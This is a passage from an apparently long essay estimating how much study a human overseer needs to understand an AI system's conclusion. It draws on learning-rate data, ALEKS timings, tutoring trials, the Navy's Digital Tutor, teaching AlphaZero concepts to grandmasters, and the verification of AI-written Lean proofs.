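Both accounts of the starting level lead to the same practical advice for an overseer. Someone who has just heard an explanation should answer a few questions about it, because their accuracy is a better predictor of how much more practice they need than any general measure of how quickly they learn. If the subject is entirely new to them, they may start well below 55%. At 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, going from 20% to 80% accuracy takes about 31 opportunities.

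*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also found that preparation affects the starting level much more than the learning rate. It analyses more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at American two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on topics that needed a lot of it, but learning rates hardly depended on students' mathematical preparation or on how mathematical the topic was. An overseer with a weak background may therefore need more practice without being a slow learner.

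These rates measure learning per attempt, not per hour. Kung points out in *The Mathematics of Growth Mindset* that the horizontal axis of a learning curve counts attempts, so a student who gets through them faster learns more per hour. If student B also took twice as long as student A on each question, B would need about eight times as long to reach 80%.

### Minutes per item

The largest set of timings comes from an experiment in ALEKS, which calls its items topics. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, analysed almost 33 million attempts to learn a topic between April 2023 and November 2024. A student first sees a worked example and then practises on new instances. The first correct answer earns one point, a correct answer straight after another earns two, and a wrong answer usually loses one. The experiment randomly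 required either five points, which a student could reach fastest with three correct answers in a row, or three points, which took two in a row.

With the five-point requirement, students spent an average of 6.6 minutes on a topic and learned 79% of the topics they tried. The median time was only 3.2 minutes, but a minority of topics took much longer and raised the average. The average is the right figure for estimating the total time for many topics. Dividing it by the success rate to account for failed attempts gives about 8.4 minutes for each topic learned.

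That average includes many topics that students partly knew already. What a student did first on a topic gives a rough way to tell these apart:

| First action | Share of topics learned | Average minutes per attempt | Minutes per topic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96% | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Wrong answer | 77% | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Looked at the explanation | 76% | 10.5 | 13.9 |

The last column is again the time divided by the success rate. An overseer learning something unfamiliar is probably more like the students in the bottom two rows, and the twelve minutes assumed for the hospital manager falls between their figures.

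The students who passed with five points took an average of 7.4 actions, counting answers and looks at the explanation, which suggests a little under a minute per action. At about that pace, the difference between 3 and 13 opportunities would be roughly ten minutes per item. But these ALEKS questions are short exercises. A question about whether an AI system's statistical argument is sound might take twenty minutes, and the same number of opportunities would then take several hours.

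McGraw Hill's advice to schools is less consistent than its data. In *ALEKS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the company tells teachers that most students should be able to complete two topics an hour (30 minutes each), or as many as ten if they know the material. *Administrative Reporting Features* gives a range of 5 to 9 topics an hour at first (about 7 to 12 minutes each), falling as students master more of the course.

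The length of a whole course gives a rough check on the two rates. Learning all 650 items of the beginning algebra map would take 91 hours at 8.4 minutes each, or 325 hours at two topics an hour. According to the FAQ, most students should plan on at least 40 hours for a course, and those who take 100 hours or more have mostly been placed in one too advanced for them. These figures fit 91 hours better than 325. The rate of two topics an hour may include time for breaks, tests and other parts of a school lesson, and an overseer's working day would need a similar allowance.

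The recorded times may be slightly too short, because the experiment ran after the release of ChatGPT. Rismanchian and colleagues found signs that ALEKS students were using chatbots in unsupervised tests, and some probably also used them while learning topics. Using a chatbot would shorten the recorded time and leave the student knowing less.

### Forgetting and relearning

Students in the ALEKS experiment forgot some of what they had learned. When a later test included a mastered topic as a random extra problem, they solved it 70% to 80% of the time soon after mastering it and about 60% of the time after several weeks. The early misses came from carelessness or shaky learning, and the later drop of about 15 percentage points came from forgetting.

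More practice at the start helped only a little. Requiring five points instead of three added about a minute and a half per topic, but raised later accuracy by less than three percentage points in the first week and less than two after several weeks. Students who began with a wrong answer gained more, over four percentage points at first, but their gain also shrank. Over two hundred topics, the lower requirement would save an overseer about five hours, and that time might be better spent on review shortly before the decision.

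Testing may slow forgetting. Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues (2018) report in *Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system* that just seeing a problem in an assessment seems to help students learn it. Learning later items also gives people practice with earlier ones, which may be why ALEKS students remember items better once they have learned several layers of material that build on them.

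Relearning usually takes less time than learning. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. Ebbinghaus was the only subject, and connected ideas may be easier to recover than meaningless syllables.

If $N$ items take an average time $\bar{t}$ each, a share $f$ of them need relearning, and relearning takes a fraction $r$ of the original time, the total is

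$$T = N\,\bar{t}\,(1 + f r).$$

At 8.4 minutes each, two hundred items take 28 hours. If 40% of them need relearning, and relearning takes 80% of the original time ($r = 0.8$, Ebbinghaus's figure for a month), the total rises to 37 hours. If relearning takes half the original time, the total is about 34 hours. The 40% is probably too high because it includes careless errors, but the formula leaves out items forgotten more than once, which would raise the total.

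### Why some steps are larger than others

In the original 27 datasets, learning rates varied much more across components than across students. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.132 log-odds for components and 0.018 for students. If the component rates are spread evenly around 0.09, a learner starting at 65% would need about five opportunities to reach 80% on a component at the 75th percentile, and about 32 on one at the 25th. When an overseer has only a few items to learn, how fast they learn them could depend more on the items than on the overseer.

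One reason is the number of things a learner has to consider at once. John Sweller, the psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, calls this element interactivity. A learner can study a list of a hundred foreign words one word at a time. Putting a few of them into a correct sentence can be harder, because the place and form of each word may depend on the others.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

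Suppose a painkiller's danger to a child depended on the child's gene copies, age, kidney function, other medicines and time since surgery, and each of these changed the effect of the others. The hospital manager could understand all five facts separately and still be unable to work out what they imply together. This might be one item on a map, but a single explanation probably wouldn't be enough to convey it.

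Earlier learning can make such a step smaller. A manager who already knows how gene copies and other medicines together determine the amount of morphine in the blood can consider that one amount instead of the two factors. So the size of a step depends on the learner as well as the item. This may be how helpful but unnecessary prerequisites save time, as the intermediate levels did for most of the kindergartners learning arithmetic.

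Two ALEKS topics show a similar contrast. To write an absolute value inequality for a graph on a number line, a student has to connect the position of the shaded segments with the direction of the inequality and notice whether the endpoints are open or closed. To simplify $(4y)^3$, a student can apply one memorised rule. Students remembered the inequality topic less well and benefited more from extra practice on it. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest that the topic's greater complexity explains this, but they call the explanation speculative because they compared only a few examples.

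### Whose learning the records describe

Nearly all these figures come from students who were taking courses meant for people like them and had met the entry requirements. ALEKS offered them only topics it classified as ready to learn. The software gave immediate feedback, hints and worked examples, and its designers had often spent years improving the material. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Paulo Carvalho, one of the researchers behind the 27-dataset study, says that all the datasets come from systems that create favourable conditions for learning.

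The choice of datasets narrowed the evidence further. Koedinger and colleagues selected 27 from hundreds, and each had to have a division into components that predicted students' answers well. They dropped two in which students started above 80%. The study didn't examine children with disabilities, as KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners* notes. The study's statement that, in favourable conditions, "anyone can learn anything they want" therefore goes well beyond the data.

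A little evidence comes from adults at work. *Effect of the Specific Training Course for Competency* followed intensive care nurses learning to take blood samples from an artery. Their scores rose by about ten points with each of seven practices, and those who started with more skill improved at almost the same rate as those who started with less. Students show a similar pattern, but this study covered a single manual procedure with a fixed checklist.

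An overseer facing a new conclusion from an AI system would have few of these advantages. Nobody would have tested the explanations on earlier learners or written a bank of practice questions, and the items might involve more interacting parts than school algebra does. But an overseer may be more motivated than a typical student and know a neighbouring field well. The school figures could therefore be too high or too low, though too low seems more likely because the material would be unfamiliar and untested. Timing the overseer on the first five or ten items, including a short test a few days later, would give a more relevant learning speed than these averages.

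## How much good tutoring shortens the way

Better teaching might get an overseer through an item in less than the 8.4 minutes that ALEKS students took. It is hard to tell from trials of tutoring how much less, because nearly all of them fix the time and measure how much more the tutored students learn. An overseer instead has a fixed list of items to learn by a deadline.

Researchers usually report extra learning in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of one standard deviation moves an average student ahead of about 84% of the comparison group. To turn such a gain into a speed, one also has to know how much the comparison group learned. If ordinary teaching raises scores by $G$ standard deviations and tutoring raises them by $d$ more in the same time, and learning proceeds at a steady pace, tutoring is

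$$s = \frac{G+d}{G} = 1 + \frac{d}{G}$$

times as fast. Suppose tutoring adds 0.4. If the ordinary class gained 1.0, the tutored students learned 1.4 times as fast, but if it gained only 0.4, they learned twice as fast.

### ALEKS against ordinary teaching

ALEKS offers students only items they are ready for, but on average they do little better than a class in which everyone gets the same lesson, so choosing items this way doesn't seem to be enough to speed up learning. Sun, Else-Quest and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of ALEKS on Mathematics Learning in K-12 and Higher Education*, pooled 33 studies with 9,238 school and college students, and found that ALEKS beat traditional teaching by only 0.05 standard deviations. The published 95% interval, −0.01 to 0.20, isn't centred on 0.05, so one of the figures may be a misprint, but the effect is small either way. Fang, Ren and colleagues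 (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of ALEKS on learning*, had already found from 15 studies that ALEKS was as good as classroom teaching but no better.

Sun and colleagues found a larger gain of 0.43 when students used ALEKS on top of their ordinary lessons, but the interval is wide, from 0.02 to 0.83. These students may also have spent more time on mathematics, and so learned more without learning faster. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between using ALEKS as the main form of teaching and as support. They found larger effects in studies where students used it for shorter periods, so part of the benefit may come from novelty.

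Students who are behind don't seem to gain more from the software than other students do. The randomised trial *The impact of a technology-based mathematics after-school program using ALEKS* assigned struggling students to 25 weeks of either a teacher-led class or ALEKS with teachers in the room, and the two groups finished at about the same level. *Measuring Efficacy of ALEKS as a Supportive Instructional Tool* (2023) reports that underachieving pupils scored higher after teacher-led lessons.

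None of this shows that the ALEKS map is wrong. Class teachers also follow an order of topics, and software that picks the right next topic still has to explain it well. Software that matched a teacher would also be useful to an overseer in a field where no teacher is available.

### The two-sigma claim

Much higher hopes for tutoring go back to *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that the average student with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (two sigma) above the average student in an ordinary class, and so ahead of about 98% of that class.

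Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* points out that nobody has replicated the result, and that besides being tutored, these students had to master each unit before moving on, with tests and extra help along the way. In Bloom's own figures, that method raised scores by one standard deviation in classes without tutors, so the tutoring itself accounts for at most one of the two standard deviations.

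Later estimates are lower. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled 96 trials of tutoring in schools and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. According to Growth Engineering, a training company, none of the trials reached two standard deviations. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found an average gain over no tutoring of 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors and 0.76 for software that responds to each step of a student's work. If the comparison students gained one standard deviation, then by these three averages tutored students learned about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

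Part of the variation comes from the choice of test. Tutoring looks more effective on a test of exactly what the tutor taught than on a broad standardised exam. Someone judging school reform may prefer the broad exam, but the narrow test is closer to an overseer's situation, because the overseer needs only the items behind one conclusion.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The strongest evidence that teaching can go much faster comes from the US Navy. Each year about 2,000 recruits train as information systems technicians, who keep ships' computer networks running. Ships still refer about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore because their own technicians can't solve them. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for a course intended to turn recruits into experts in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for initial training. *Accelerating Development of Expertise*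 (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the course and its five evaluations. Fletcher and Morrison worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which ran the last four as an outside body.

The developers began with human tutors. They had candidates teach a student for half an hour. They chose 24 who knew their part of the subject thoroughly and could teach it one to one. These tutors taught nearly all of a 16-week course to a class that began with 15 sailors. The developers recorded the sessions, turned them into software, tested each part on learners and revised it until it worked.

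The resulting Digital Tutor sets problems on the same network systems that ships use and tracks what the learner does. It asks learners why something worked or failed, rarely gives them the answer, and calls a human instructor when it can't handle the conversation. Learners spend about a week on each topic, and those who finish early get harder problems instead of leaving sooner.

Sailors typically spent six hours a day with the Tutor and two in a study hall with a Navy instructor. Over 16 five-day weeks, that comes to about 640 hours, 480 of tutoring and 160 of study hall. The full curriculum covered about 500 core ideas, so each took an average of 77 minutes, nine times as long as an ALEKS topic. The ideas were probably larger than algebra items, and expertise takes more practice than passing a short exercise. Even with excellent teaching, an overseer might need more than an hour per item.

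#### What the final evaluation found

In spring 2012, the evaluators compared three groups of 12: graduates of the Digital Tutor, graduates of a 35-week classroom course, and technicians with an average of 9.6 years of experience. In the main exercise, teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults taken from the Navy's records. The first two rows of the table show the combined results of each group's four teams.

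| | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Faults repaired | 104 | 33 | 52 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Unnecessary steps, per attempt | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The Tutor's graduates repaired twice as many faults as the experienced technicians and three times as many as the classroom graduates. They were also the only ones to attempt any of the hardest faults, and they repaired three of the five.

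On the security exercise, however, the same sailors did no better than the classroom graduates and worse than the technicians. The expert tutor for that part of the course had left early, so the developers had no good tutoring to copy and used lectures for much of the teaching. This suggests that the sailors' advantage elsewhere came from the tutoring rather than from unusual ability. But the comparison is weak, because each group had only four teams and the Tutor teams' security scores varied widely.

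The published effect sizes for fault repair need careful reading. Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, gave the Tutor teams' advantage as 0.85 standard deviations over the technicians and 1.13 over the classroom graduates. Two years later they gave 4.19 and 7.98 for the same exercise. The Tutor teams had averaged 3.78 points out of 5 per fault and the technicians 2.00. The smaller figure results from dividing this difference by the spread of scores on individual faults:

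$$\frac{3.78 - 2.00}{2.09} \approx 0.85.$$

The larger figure compares the teams' total scores, which averaged 132.4 and 70.0. Dividing the difference by the spread between teams, about 12.9, gives 4.8, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 4.19. The effect looks very large because whole teams' total scores vary much less than scores on single faults, which makes the divisor small. Neither figure is comparable with Bloom's figure of two, which describes individual students.

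#### Who took part

Fletcher and Morrison do not say that recruits were randomly assigned to the two courses. The groups had similar scores on the military's aptitude test, though the classroom students averaged about four percentile points higher. The 12 classroom graduates were the first in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, so they were probably better than their classmates. The Tutor's 12 graduates came from two classes of 20. Fletcher and Morrison mention a random choice, but do not make clear whether the evaluators chose the 12 at random from all 40 graduates or only divided them randomly between two weeks of testing.

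The two reports also differ on how typical the experienced technicians were. In 2012, Morrison and Fletcher called them representative of technicians with that much experience. In 2014, they wrote that commanders had picked especially capable ones. Beating the best technicians in port would be much more impressive than beating typical ones.

#### Why 16 weeks did not replace nine years

The evaluation doesn't support a speed-up of about 30, the ratio of 9.6 years to 16 weeks. Technicians at sea spend most of their time keeping systems running, and on large ships they often specialise in one area, whereas the written test covered the whole subject. Some of what they had learned was also out of date.

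The choice of faults probably hurt the experienced technicians too. The evaluators took the faults from about 20,000 requests that ships had sent ashore because their own technicians couldn't solve the problem. The faults were realistic and important, but experienced technicians tend to fail on them. A test of ordinary daily work might have produced a smaller gap.

Sherlock, an earlier computer trainer for Air Force electronics technicians, improved their diagnosis of rare, difficult faults about as much in 20 to 25 hours as four years on the job did. A technician might meet such a fault once a year at work but several times in an afternoon of training. An overseer could benefit in the same way from studying many past errors in a short time, if somebody has collected them.

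The classroom course is a better baseline for speed. It took 35 weeks at eight hours a day, or about 1,400 hours, which is 2.2 times the Tutor's 640. In an earlier evaluation, 20 sailors who had completed only seven weeks of the Tutor did better than 20 graduates of a classroom course that lasted 19 weeks, 2.7 times as long. The Tutor's students learned more in both cases, so the true speed-up on the tested material could be higher. But the 35-week course also prepared students for civilian certifications, and the time it spent on untested material inflates the 2.2 figure.

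The 12 graduates of the human-tutored version also did well, scoring 144 on a written test, compared with 86 for technicians with an average of 7.2 years of experience. They scored higher on fault repair too, though that difference could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the choice of problems and the individual teaching, whether or not a computer provides them.

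#### Whether it lasted and what it cost

The Tutor's graduates took the final tests within about a month of finishing the course, so the results are weak evidence about long-term memory. An 18-week civilian version later trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who had looked for IT work had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. When the Navy ran the Tutor alongside its usual training, a comparison of sailors already working in the fleet raised doubts about the Tutor's effectiveness.

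The course was expensive to build. About half the funding went to recruiting the human tutors and running their version. Matuschak, in the notes *DARPA Digital Tutor*, cites a news report that Acuitus, the apparent developer, received over $50 million from US government agencies, though not all of it was for this course. Fletcher has elsewhere estimated that tutoring software can cost up to $50,000 per hour of instruction, or $24 million for 480 hours. Matuschak also found the published description of the design not detailed enough to build on, so another team could not easily copy the course.

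The Navy could spread that cost over thousands of recruits. By one estimate that Fletcher and Morrison cite, reaching the same standard through classroom training and seven years of work costs about 62% more per person. But more than three years passed between the start of the human-tutored course and the test of the finished software. An organisation that needs one overseer to understand one conclusion next month can't prepare that way.

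### Tutors built on language models

A language model can explain almost any subject in conversation, which might remove much of the cost of building a course. The trials so far show that it can teach well when people have prepared the material or check what it writes.

One trial measured both learning and time. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Chance decided which topic each student learned in which way. The students gained more than twice as much from the AI lesson, and typically spent 49 minutes on it instead of 60 in class. Per minute, that is at least

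$$2 \times \frac{60}{49} \approx 2.4$$

times as fast. But each lesson covered a single topic and the test came straight afterwards. The researchers had also given the tutor worked solutions and a carefully designed sequence of questions, so it didn't have to work out the physics or plan the lesson.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, compared AI tutoring with human tutoring among 165 students at five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors, while others received messages that the LearnLM model drafted and an expert tutor checked. The tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts with little or no change. Students in the LearnLM group did at least as well as those with human tutors on every measure, and solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61%.

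This suggests that a supervised model can teach as well as a good human tutor, at least in short text conversations about school mathematics. It doesn't show that the model teaches faster than classroom teaching, because both groups had tutoring. An expert also read every message before it was sent, and nobody could provide that check if no available expert knows the overseer's subject.

Some trials compare AI tutoring with no extra teaching. De Simone and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank found that a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which students used GPT-4 with guidance from teachers, raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations. The comparison students had no additional lessons, so the gain combines the effects of the AI and of more time spent learning.

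In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of language-model tutors up to this autumn and concluded that such tutors can improve learning, depending on how they structure the teaching, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure the result. Many studies had judged the quality of the tutoring, but far fewer had measured what people learned. Evidence on whether people could use what they learned in new situations or remember it later was especially scarce.

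### Better performance without learning

Trials that test people only while they have an AI's help can greatly overstate how much they learn. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but worse on an exam taken without it than students who had no AI. Another group used a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students with no AI, but their exam scores were about the same.

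Measured by the exam, the hint-giving version barely changed the speed of learning (the speed-up was close to 1), although practice results alone would suggest that it more than doubled it. Students solved more problems with its help but learned no more mathematics than students who had worked without it. The tutor's design still mattered, because the hints avoided the harm that unrestricted access caused.

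An overseer can be in the same position. Suppose the hospital manager correctly answers nine out of ten questions about codeine with an AI tutor and four out of ten without it. The manager's explanatory distance depends on the score without the tutor. With the tutor's help the manager might still make good decisions, but the hospital would be relying on the tutor's knowledge as well.

A tutor can make this problem worse by being too helpful. If it supplies each missing step as soon as the overseer hesitates, the session will be short and feel successful, but the overseer will get little practice finding the steps. The Digital Tutor, whose graduates took their tests without its help, regularly asks why and rarely gives the answer. This makes sessions slower but may save time overall.

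### How large a speed-up to expect

Few studies measure time directly. Fletcher and Morrison cite evidence that letting people skip what they already know reduces training time by as much as a third. Navy technical courses that switched to self-paced computer lessons took 10% to 31% less time, and sailors did no worse in later training. Cutting training time by a fraction $x$ means learning $1/(1-x)$ times as fast, so saving a third of the time means learning 1.5 times as fast.

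| Teaching | Compared with | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ALEKS | classroom teaching | 1 |
| Self-paced computer courses | fixed-pace courses | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| School tutoring, if the comparison group gains one standard deviation | no tutoring | 1.4 |
| AI tutor, one prepared physics lesson | active class | at least 2.4 |
| Digital Tutor | classroom courses | 2.2 to 2.7, possibly more |

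An overseer using existing software or a competent tutor can reasonably plan to learn at 1 to 1.5 times the speed of ordinary teaching. Learning 2 to 3 times as fast seems possible with a specially prepared course, but the evidence comes from small studies of unusually well-prepared teaching. At these speeds, a 60-hour classroom course would take 40 to 60 hours with existing software or a competent tutor, and 20 to 30 hours with a specially prepared course.

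The higher range applies only if someone already understands the subject well enough to choose the problems and check the explanations. Preparation time also counts if the decision has to wait for it. A course that takes 100 hours to prepare and saves one overseer 30 hours delays the decision, though it could be worthwhile for a group of ten who will judge many conclusions in the same field.

Dividing the figure of 8.4 minutes per topic by 1.5 because the overseer will have self-paced software would count the same advantage twice, since the figure comes from students who were already using such software. A further reduction would need evidence that the new tutor is faster than ALEKS on items of similar size.

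Much of the time self-pacing saves comes from skipping what people already know. If an adaptive assessment has already removed those items from the overseer's list, a tutor can't save time by skipping them. For an overseer who starts with an accurate list and would otherwise learn from ALEKS-like software, the safest assumption is a speed-up of 1 (no time saved) until an unaided test, taken at least several days after the first lessons, shows faster learning.

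## Estimating the distance to a conclusion reached by an AI system

An overseer who lacks a few dozen items might need anything from an afternoon to several weeks of full-time study. The estimate multiplies the number of missing items $n$, the practice opportunities that each item takes $k$, and the minutes per opportunity $m$:

$$T = \frac{n\,k\,m}{60}\ \text{hours}.$$

| | Low | Middle | High |
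|---|---|---|---|
| Missing items | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| Practice opportunities per item | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Minutes per opportunity | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Minutes per item | 8 | 28 | 104 |
| Total time | 3 hours | 19 hours | 139 hours |

These inputs are illustrative, and only the numbers of practice opportunities are based on data. Those numbers are rounded from Koedinger and colleagues' 27 datasets, where students with high, typical and low starting accuracy needed 3.7, 6.5 and 13.1 opportunities to reach 80% accuracy.

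The high estimate is about 42 times the low one. Minutes per opportunity contribute slightly more to this spread than the other inputs. They vary by a factor of 4, compared with 3.25 for practice opportunities and 3.2 for the number of items. Changing one input at a time from the middle estimate gives totals of 12 to 37 hours for the number of items, 11 to 35 for practice opportunities, and 9 to 37 for minutes. A perfect map would settle the number of items, but the longest estimate would still be 13 times the shortest.

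If the three inputs varied independently, they would rarely all be at their extremes together, and combining their ranges as independent errors on a logarithmic scale would give roughly 7 to 60 hours. But an unfamiliar subject probably raises all three, because the overseer lacks more items, starts each one at a lower level and takes longer over each question. The high estimate is therefore more plausible for an overseer from outside the field than independence would suggest.

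### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

ALEKS students needed an average of 8.4 minutes per topic, or between 5.7 and 13.9 depending on how much of it they seemed to know already. At the shortest time, 25 items would take about 2 hours. At the average, 40 items would take about 6 hours, and at the longest, 80 items would take about 19. The Navy's Digital Tutor spent an average of 77 minutes on each core idea, and at that pace 40 items would take 51 hours. With measured values, the total varies far more with the time per item than with the number of items, and much of the difference between the two courses probably comes from the size of their items.

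For the number of items, Jansen's graph of research papers offers a rough substitute. A contribution in that graph has 6.1 prerequisites on average. If each of those has 6.1 of its own, and none of them overlap, a conclusion and the two levels below it contain

$$1 + 6.1 + 6.1^2 \approx 44$$

items, close to the middle assumption of 40. A third level would bring the total to about 271. At 28 minutes per item, that is the difference between 21 hours and 127, so it matters a great deal how far down the overseer's own knowledge begins. Real totals would be smaller because prerequisites do overlap. About a third of those in the graph are earlier contributions from the same paper, which several of the paper's later contributions may share.

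A typical student needs about 17 opportunities per item to reach 90% accuracy. Aiming for that instead of 80% would raise the middle estimate from 19 hours to 45, before allowing for forgetting.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Students of algebra and naval networks had teachers who already understood the subject. AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, offers a test without such teachers. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) looked inside it for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

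They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 68% against the weaker one, so these positions probably required something that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several that it judged worse, and recorded the network's internal activity after every move as a list of numbers. They then searched for a list of weights, $v$, that gave the preferred continuation the higher score throughout:

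$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every move } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activity after move $t$ in the preferred and the worse continuation. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimizing it produces a concept that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible. A working version also has to require a positive gap between the scores, since otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Each solution is a candidate concept with no name or explanation.

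Many candidates applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already had. Schut and colleagues looked for the useful ones by trying to teach them to a weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining concept better than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 would pass both stages.

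One of the grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three were rated between 2700 and 2800. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

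| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no control group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so part of the gain may have come from practice or from an easier second set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality.

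One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four plans before studying it and two afterwards. One example included a line in which White trades the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting advantage, which goes against what chess players normally learn.

The lesson failed for another concept, that of playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because one reply seemed to let Black keep the extra material. According to AlphaZero's evaluation, that reply left Black's rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues thought the concept might be inherently difficult and need more examples.

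The combined scores rose by about 0.94 in log-odds after four worked examples per concept, or 0.24 per example. If that pace continued, the grandmasters would need another six or seven examples to reach 80%, making ten or eleven per concept. This is within the estimate's assumed range of 4 to 13, but with so few puzzles it is only a rough check. Schut and colleagues limited the number of puzzles because each one could take considerable time to analyse, so the assumed minutes may be too low.

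The experiment suggests that people can learn some of a more capable system's concepts, even ones nobody can put into words. But the learners were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had kept only concepts that passed a test of teachability. An overseer cannot select concepts this way and has to deal with whichever ones a conclusion depends on.

### Checking AI-written proofs

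A larger test came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs in which the Mathlib library is written.

Experts checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the times of each test in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time on the day of release, and by 19:06 a second, independently written checker had accepted the proof after running for 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified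 both the statement and the proof as correct.

Their certificate answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that exact statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

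The first question needs human judgement, while software can do most of the checking for the others. Buzzard warned that AI-written code needs these tests before anyone relies on it. At the time, nobody had run them systematically on the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

The first question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of it. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof. But the checkers are ordinary programs, and dozens of other people also compiled the code successfully.

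#### The Yang–Mills committee

The same question took much longer to answer for a result in physics. OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that a kind of theory physicists use to describe the forces between particles has a sound mathematical definition. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, dates the announcement to late October. The written version was 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI gave it to five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

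According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still checking on 3 November that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and hoped to finish very soon. By 25 November they had checked and reported on OpenAI's first submission. The whole review therefore took at most about a month.

A computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard part was to decide "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

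An overseer who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would have missed the first problem. Finding it required knowing what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, so the computer check did not remove the need for expertise.

### Understanding the proofs

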